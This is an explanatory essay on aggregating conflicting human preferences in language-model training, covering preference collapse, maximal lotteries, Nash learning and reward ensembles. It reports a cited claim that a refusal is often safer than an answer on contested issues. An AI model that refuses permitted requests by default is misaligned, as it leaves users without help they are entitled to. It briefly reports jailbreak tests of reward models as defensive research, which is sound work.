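A single score cannot represent a rater's preferences when the rater finds some answers impossible to compare. Suppose a rater cannot choose between a comforting answer and a blunt one, and still cannot choose after someone makes the blunt answer slightly clearer. If we treated this as a tie, the comforting answer would need the same score as both versions of the blunt answer, although the rater prefers the clearer version. We can test for a tie by slightly improving one response, which should settle a choice between equals but often won't settle one between responses that the rater cannot compare. Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs that raters could not compare from their data.

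The rules give four different results for the two raters, and only the average responds to numbers:

| Rule | One rater of each kind | Nine like the first, one like the second |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | *A* | *A*, by more |
| Equivocal target | *C* | *C* |
| Minimax regret, single response | *A* and *B* tie | *A* and *B* tie |
| Partial order based on unanimity | Nothing ranked | Nothing ranked |

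The partial order is empty because the raters rank the three responses in exactly opposite orders. This describes their disagreement accurately, but the model still has to write something. Eckersley suggests that a system could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a better option, treat the unranked options as equal, or do research to break the tie. He accepts that none of these is ideal. A chatbot could often ask which kind of answer the user wants, which takes little effort when the choice is about tone. Asking would not help when the disagreement is about harm to somebody else.

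Eckersley also conjectures that powerful AI systems with uncertain objectives would be less likely to disempower people than systems that are certain of their goals. The conjecture concerns systems far more autonomous than a chatbot.

### Uncertainty about morality itself

A more ambitious proposal from 2026 applies maximum entropy to moral theories. An AI system would hold a probability distribution over many theories, and each new argument or experience would change that distribution only as much as necessary. Fixed constraints would protect people's welfare, maintain human oversight and make irreversible decisions very hard to take. The proposal uses entropy as a rule for learning and does not treat variety as good in itself.

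Assigning probabilities to several theories differs from using an equivocal utility function because it keeps the uncertainty in the probabilities instead of moving the values closer together. If a response is disastrous according to a theory with a probability of 5%, the system can still take the size of the disaster into account. In an equivocal utility function, the same judgement might lower the response's score only slightly, or not at all.

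To choose actions, the proposal suggests weighting each action's value under every theory by that theory's probability, which requires putting all the theories on one scale. Near-identical theories could also gain weight because each is counted separately, as happens with near-copies of a response. The proposal acknowledges both of these familiar problems and suggests remedies, such as discounting similar theories, but leaves the details open. Entropy contributes little to the proposal's caution, which comes mainly from the fixed constraints and from extra weight on avoiding severe or irreversible harm. A developer could add both to a system that learned its values in some other way.

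## Can the training target keep the disagreement?

Assigning probabilities to several moral theories keeps the conflict between them visible. Developers can treat raters the same way by choosing a training target that preserves the raters' disagreement. Standard training loses that disagreement both when the reward model merges the labels and when the policy is optimized for the merged reward.

### Why the policy settles on one response

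Suppose 51% of raters prefer *A* to *B*, and the reward model matches this split exactly by scoring *A* higher by log(51/49), or 0.04. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use this example to show that a policy with no drift penalty would write *A* every time. Its expected reward is the average of the two scores, weighted by how often it writes each response, so it is highest when the policy writes only *A*. They use the term "preference collapse" for the near-disappearance of minority preferences.

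The drift penalty only weakens this effect. If the starting model produces both responses equally often, the trained policy produces *A* 51% of the time with a penalty coefficient of 1, 60% with 0.1 and 98% with 0.01.

A coefficient of 1 matches the raters here only because the starting model wrote *A* and *B* equally often. Suppose it wrote *A* 90% of the time, and 70% of raters prefer *B*. After training with a coefficient of 1, the policy would still write *A* 79% of the time. Xiao and colleagues stress that this kind of mismatch comes from the penalty, not the reward model, because the penalty carries over the biases of a starting model that nobody has yet aligned with anyone's preferences.

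### Matching frequencies to preferences

Their remedy replaces the drift penalty with a term that rewards variety:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y|x)\big]$$

The average of −log π is the entropy of the policy. To see what this objective achieves, let π\* be the policy that writes each response with probability e^*r*/*Z*, where *Z* is the sum of e^*r* over all responses. Then *r* equals log π\* + log *Z*, and the objective becomes

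$$\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

averaged over prompts. This is highest when π equals π\*. With two responses and a 51–49 split, the policy then writes *A* 51% of the time, whatever the starting model did. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other penalty of this general form has the same effect, apart from added terms that don't change the solution.

However, the policy matches the reward model, which may not match the raters. In the Borda example, 55 raters rank the responses *A*, *B*, *C* and 45 rank them *B*, *C*, *A*. The fitted scores for *A*, *B* and *C* were 0, 0.53 and −0.99, so a matching policy would write *A* 33% of the time, *B* 55% and *C* 12%, even though nobody ranks *C* first and everyone prefers *B* to it.

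An entropy term also causes a practical problem when the responses are text. OPT-1.3B, the smaller model in the experiments, chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,272, so nearly all possible responses are gibberish, and the entropy term rewards the model for spreading probability over them. The model trained this way produced unreadable text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. Perplexity measures how improbable text is, and it usually rises as quality falls. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy term only to responses that resemble natural language and heavily penalised the rest.

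With that change, the distance between the policy's frequencies and those the reward implies fell from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. The method was built to reduce this distance, and the experiments did not check the frequencies against a population of people.

Matching also makes sense only for some prompts. If 10% of raters are wrong about a drug dose, a matching policy will give the wrong dose about 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues want matching only where there is no single correct answer, so somebody has to sort the prompts first.

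### A range of utilities for each response

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed another approach, distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single value. A wide distribution suggests that people value the response very differently. More data will not narrow it, because the width represents disagreement rather than a shortage of labels.

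In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation *s* for each response, and predicts

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *A*'s mean is 1 and *B*'s is 0, and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters will prefer *A*. With standard deviations of 2, it predicts 64%. Training can tell a contested response from a mediocre one because the contested one splits the vote even against responses that everyone considers poor. A second version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced utility values.

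The main experiment used the Anthropic dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated *r*², the share of the variation in utility that the responses themselves explain. The simpler version gave 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop revealed a conflict between the two goals, even though the model had no information about it. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A developer can compare these figures only within one version, because 0.53 indicates mixed goals in the simpler version but a single goal in the categorical one.

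They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test paired a safe response with a harmful one:

| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
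| Categorical, mean utility | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row scores each response by the utility at the bottom 1% of its distribution, so a response does badly if even a small part of the distribution is very low. The whole gain came from this cautious scoring, since scoring by the mean did worse than standard training. The results are dated, and they come from reward models choosing between prepared responses, not from policies trained on those rewards.

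Scoring by the lowest 1% suits jailbreaks because the dissent there is about harm. Applied everywhere, it would also mark down a joke or a political argument that a few people dislike. Another weakness is that the method treats the utilities of two responses as independent. Suppose raters disagree sharply about an answer but all prefer a version with one typo corrected. The method would still predict an almost even split, because it gives both versions wide distributions with nearly equal means, which show that raters disagree but not who disagrees with whom.

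### A lottery that no other lottery beats

A developer can also skip scores and work directly with the preference shares. One way to do this is the maximal lottery, a voting rule that returns probabilities instead of a winner. The mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965, and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn later developed it.

Let *M(a,b)* be the share of people who prefer *a* to *b* minus the share who prefer *b* to *a*. A lottery *p* over the responses is maximal if, for every response *b*,

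$$\sum_a p(a)\,M(a,b) \ge 0$$

On average, a response drawn from *p* then has at least as much majority support as any fixed rival, and therefore at least as much as a response drawn from any rival lottery.

For Condorcet's three raters, *A* beats *B*, *B* beats *C* and *C* beats *A*, each by a margin of one third. The condition gives three inequalities:

- against *B*, *p(A)* must be at least *p(C)*;
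- against *C*, *p(B)* must be at least *p(A)*;
- against *A*, *p(C)* must be at least *p(B)*.

All three hold only if the probabilities are equal, so each response gets one third.

Each response's weight here depends on the margin between the other two, not on its share of supporters. With 36, 33 and 31 raters in the three camps, the margins are 0.34 for *A* over *B*, 0.38 for *B* over *C* and 0.28 for *C* over *A*. The maximal lottery therefore gives *A* 38%, *B* 28% and *C* 34%, so *B* has a smaller probability than *C* even though more raters rank it first.

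If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. Among the 100 raters of the Borda example, *A* beats both rivals by 55 to 45, a margin of 0.1. Any lottery that sometimes chose *B* or *C* would lose to *A* on average, so the maximal lottery always picks *A*, even though 45 raters rank it last. With only two responses, the one preferred by a majority of any size gets all the probability, so this method can also cause preference collapse.

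The rule does handle near-copies well. If the pool contains an exact copy of *C*, the two versions split *C*'s original third, and *A* and *B* keep theirs. Under the Borda count, the same copy made *B* the winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's main conditions. Because the group can choose a lottery, it has a way out of the circle that is not available with Arrow's rankings.

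### Training as a two-player game

A language model cannot list every possible response and solve the inequalities. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) turns the task into a game between two policies. Both answer the same prompt, and each tries to maximise the chance that a rater would prefer its answer. The training target is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where *P*(π ≻ π′) is the average preference share of π's answers over those of π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, at which neither player can gain by changing policy. Since the two players have the same options, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this policy is the maximal lottery, provided that indifferent raters choose at random. Nash learning also has the best possible worst-case distortion under the assumptions described earlier.

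In practice, developers train one model to predict which of two responses a rater would prefer, then train the policy against versions of itself. One simple rule multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate against the current policy. Suppose the raters are Condorcet's and the policy writes *A* half the time and *B* and *C* a quarter each. *C* then wins 54% of its comparisons, *A* 50% and *B* 46%, so the policy shifts towards *C*. Once *C* is common, the policy shifts towards *B*, and then towards *A*. It can keep cycling around the equilibrium without converging.

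*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* addresses this with an algorithm called Nash-MD, which trains the policy against a blend of itself and the starting model. Using this blend as the opponent pulls the game towards a fixed point. With a drift penalty on both players, the equilibrium is unique, and the paper proves that the policy converges to it when each response has its own adjustable probability, a condition real networks do not meet. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a more realistic case, finds a possible source of instability in plain self-play, and adds a stabilising step. Some other guarantees cover only the average of all the policies from a training run, which is less useful to a developer who wants to release the last one.

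Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, which had to name a favourite colour. Each dataset contained 2,048 comparisons by simulated raters.

| Simulated raters | Standard training | Maximal-lottery training |
|---|---|---|
| Two prefer red, then green, then blue; three prefer blue, then red, then green | Red, nearly always | Blue, nearly always |
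| The same five without green | Blue, nearly always | Blue, nearly always |
| Three whose majorities form a circle | One colour (green in this run) | About a third each |

The last row shows the most arbitrary case of preference collapse. The three colours should have equal rewards, but small random differences in training gave green a slight lead, and optimisation amplified that lead into collapse. The experiment confirms that the theory works in a trained network, but it is a toy example with three one-word answers, known preferences and a drift penalty too weak to restrain the standard policy. In the first two rows, the lottery method also ignored the 40% who preferred red.

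### When does the equilibrium stay mixed?

Liu and colleagues show that if no pair is tied, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and a mixture otherwise. A mixture must contain at least three responses, because with only two, the winner of their direct comparison would get all the probability. A cycle among some of the responses does not guarantee a mixture. In the earlier example, where three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53%, the fourth gets all the probability.

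Some researchers conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences without added regularisation. Their argument relies on there rarely being a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, when many responses are ranked at random. But real elections nearly always have a Condorcet winner. Even when there is none, the policy mixes several responses because the majorities conflict, not because a minority is large. If 51% of people agree on their favourite response, the policy never produces the favourite of the other 49%, even if they are united.

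A single vote can also change the mixture sharply. Suppose *A* beats *B* and *B* beats *C*, both by two-thirds to one-third, while *C* beats *A* by one vote in a large population. The maximal lottery gives *A* and *C* almost half each. If one rater changes sides so that *A* beats *C*, *A* becomes the Condorcet winner and *C*'s share drops to zero. A drift penalty smooths the jump, but the exact probabilities are still unreliable when a developer estimates close majorities from a few labels.

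Randomness is easier to defend for some questions than for others. Few people would mind if a chatbot's favourite colour varied. Someone who asks whether to withdraw a relative's life support has reason to object if the advice depends on a random draw, especially if the same question gets the opposite answer the next day. A lottery may be a fair way to divide influence among raters, but the person asking did not agree to it.

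### Splitting a ranking from a circle

Nash learning needs a preference model that can represent circular preferences. The most direct kind processes two responses together, so comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 runs. The General Preference Model, an earlier method, processes each response once and turns it into a vector. In two dimensions, the log-odds that one response beats another depend on the lengths of their vectors and the sine of the angle between them. Three vectors 120 degrees apart represent a circular preference, and with suitable lengths they give exactly the two-thirds majorities of Condorcet's raters.

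Huang and colleagues, in their May 2026 paper on transitivity and cyclicity, prove that this design can fail when one response beats every member of a preference cycle. In two dimensions, a response beats only those whose arrows lie within the half-turn to one side of its own. The arrows of a cycle point all the way round, so no response can beat them all. More dimensions help, but for any fixed number, there is some cycle for which the design cannot represent an overall winner.

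Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary score *r* to the arrows *v*:

$$\log\frac{P(y \succ z)}{P(z \succ y)} = \big(r(y) - r(z)\big) + v_y^{\top} W v_z$$

The matrix *W* makes the second term change sign when *y* and *z* are swapped. The formula follows a theorem from game theory that any such set of preferences splits uniquely into a ranking and a cyclic part, in which each response's advantages average to zero over all opponents. For the camps of 36, 33 and 31 raters, the ranking part gives *A*, *B* and *C* scores of 0.04, 0.03 and −0.07. The cyclic part adds 0.69 to each response against the next one in the cycle, so a ranking explains almost nothing about these raters' majorities.

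Huang and colleagues start training with the ranking part and add the cyclic part gradually, aiming to establish general quality before finer conflicts. Between the first and fourth rounds, the ranking part's weight falls from 2 to 1.5 and the cyclic part's rises from 0 to 0.5. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judges responses to difficult prompts, a policy trained with the full method on a small preference model's signals won 46.8% of comparisons. Self-play won 40.9% with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward and 42.1% with the General Preference Model.

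These gains are larger than the roughly one-point improvements in the preference model, but they measure whether answers improved by a single judge's standards, not whether any disagreement survived. The theorem's clean split also requires the arrows to average zero, and in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore contain some of the ranking, so a developer could not use its size to measure how circular people's preferences are.

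### Several rewards in the right proportions

If 45% of raters want something different, a developer may want about 45% of the training target to reflect them. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep several reward functions, each with a weight, and train a separate policy on each. They call such an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that favour one response equals its preference share. An ensemble is calibrated to within ε if

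$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where *p* is the true preference share, *p̂* is the ensemble's, and the average covers prompts and pairs of responses.

Two functions are enough to reproduce all three of the 100 raters' preference shares exactly. One ranks *A*, *B*, *C* and has a weight of 0.55, and the other ranks *B*, *C*, *A* and has a weight of 0.45. A single ranking, treated as a yes-or-no vote on each pair, has an average squared error of at least 0.135.

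Large populations don't require large ensembles. If a developer copied the preferences of *k* randomly chosen raters, the expected squared error on each pair would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). So some set of 25 functions has an error of 0.01 or less, whether the population is a thousand or a billion. However, Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in general (unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt), even for one prompt with known preference shares.

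They also prove that developers can remove functions with extreme views without making the calibration much worse. The guarantee is weakest where people disagree most, because a function counts as extreme only if it disagrees with raters several times as often as the best possible function does. In MultiPref, one of their datasets, the average majority was only 63%, so even the best function disagrees with a random rater at least 37% of the time. If the threshold is three times as often, a function would have to disagree more than 100% of the time to count as extreme, so none can. At lower thresholds, the theorem allows extreme functions to make up more than half the ensemble.

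Their practical method builds the ensemble one function at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the fraction of raters who preferred each response, instead of on the majority's choice.
2. Calculate how far the ensemble's preference shares are from the raters'.
3. Train another reward model on those errors and add it to the ensemble.
4. Readjust all the weights, then return to step 2.

This needs several judgements of each pair, but not the raters' identities. Halpern and colleagues tried it on four datasets, three with human judgements and one with scores from other models. On prompts held out from training, ensembles of two to four rewards had lower error than any single yes-or-no reward could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six rewards. The reward models also ranked new responses differently, so they weren't duplicates of one another.

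That comparison somewhat overstates the ensemble's advantage. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split, by giving the two options slightly different scores. The better argument for the ensemble is that it can supply a set of policies that each follow a consistent view, which the ordinary model cannot.

Those views may not belong to real groups, because different populations can have the same preference shares. For example, an ensemble might contain two equally weighted functions, one ranking three responses *A*, *B*, *C* and the other ranking them *C*, *B*, *A*. This ensemble is perfectly calibrated to the earlier pair of raters, whose orders are *B*, *A*, *C* and *C*, *A*, *B*. But it puts *A* first half the time, although *A* is neither rater's favourite. Halpern and colleagues accept that matching top choices would require asking raters for rankings, or for the best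 of several responses.

### Using an ensemble

The developer then has several policies and must decide how to use them to answer a user. Halpern and colleagues describe three options. The system can query all the policies and either show the user several answers or merge them into one. It can choose the policy that best fits what the user says they want. Or it can draw a policy at random according to the weights. For the 100 raters, this would give *A* 55% of the time and *B* 45%.

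Random draws suit stories and images, where variety across requests is valuable. They again raise the objection to deciding moral advice by chance, and Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues. Showing several answers avoids the random choice but takes more computation, since every policy has to run on every request. The computation needed for training also grows in proportion to the number of rewards. Max-min training protects minorities with a single policy, but it has to find one compromise for everybody.

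Some tasks require a single answer. A moderator either removes a post or leaves it up, and a hospital can give a kidney to only one patient. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes keeping people's preferences separate until a decision is needed. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions, and Freedman cites evidence that about ten comparisons are enough to estimate a new person's weights. A language model proposes several candidate decisions, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks one.

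Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and is unaffected by copies of a candidate. In tests with simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, both the voting rule and the jury's make-up could change the outcome substantially. The losing side still loses. But unlike a pooled reward, this system lets anyone with access see how the jury voted and what another rule would have chosen, and it lets developers add new jurors as values change without retraining the language model.

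### Giving up the common target

Personalisation goes further and trains or adjusts the model for each user, so that some people can get blunt answers and others cautious ones, as they prefer. This is often the simplest solution for tone, length and style, since each user's choice affects only that user. Like Freedman's jury, it avoids training a separate reward model from scratch for each person, because no single user supplies enough comparisons to do so.

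In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues warn that a personalised model may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. This is one reason the 2025 ensemble is deliberately small. A handful of policies preserves some variety without giving each user their own version of the truth. Personalisation also cannot settle disputes where one person's answer affects someone else. A model tuned to the landlord who wants a stern letter will write a sterner one, and the tenant who receives it has no say in the tuning.
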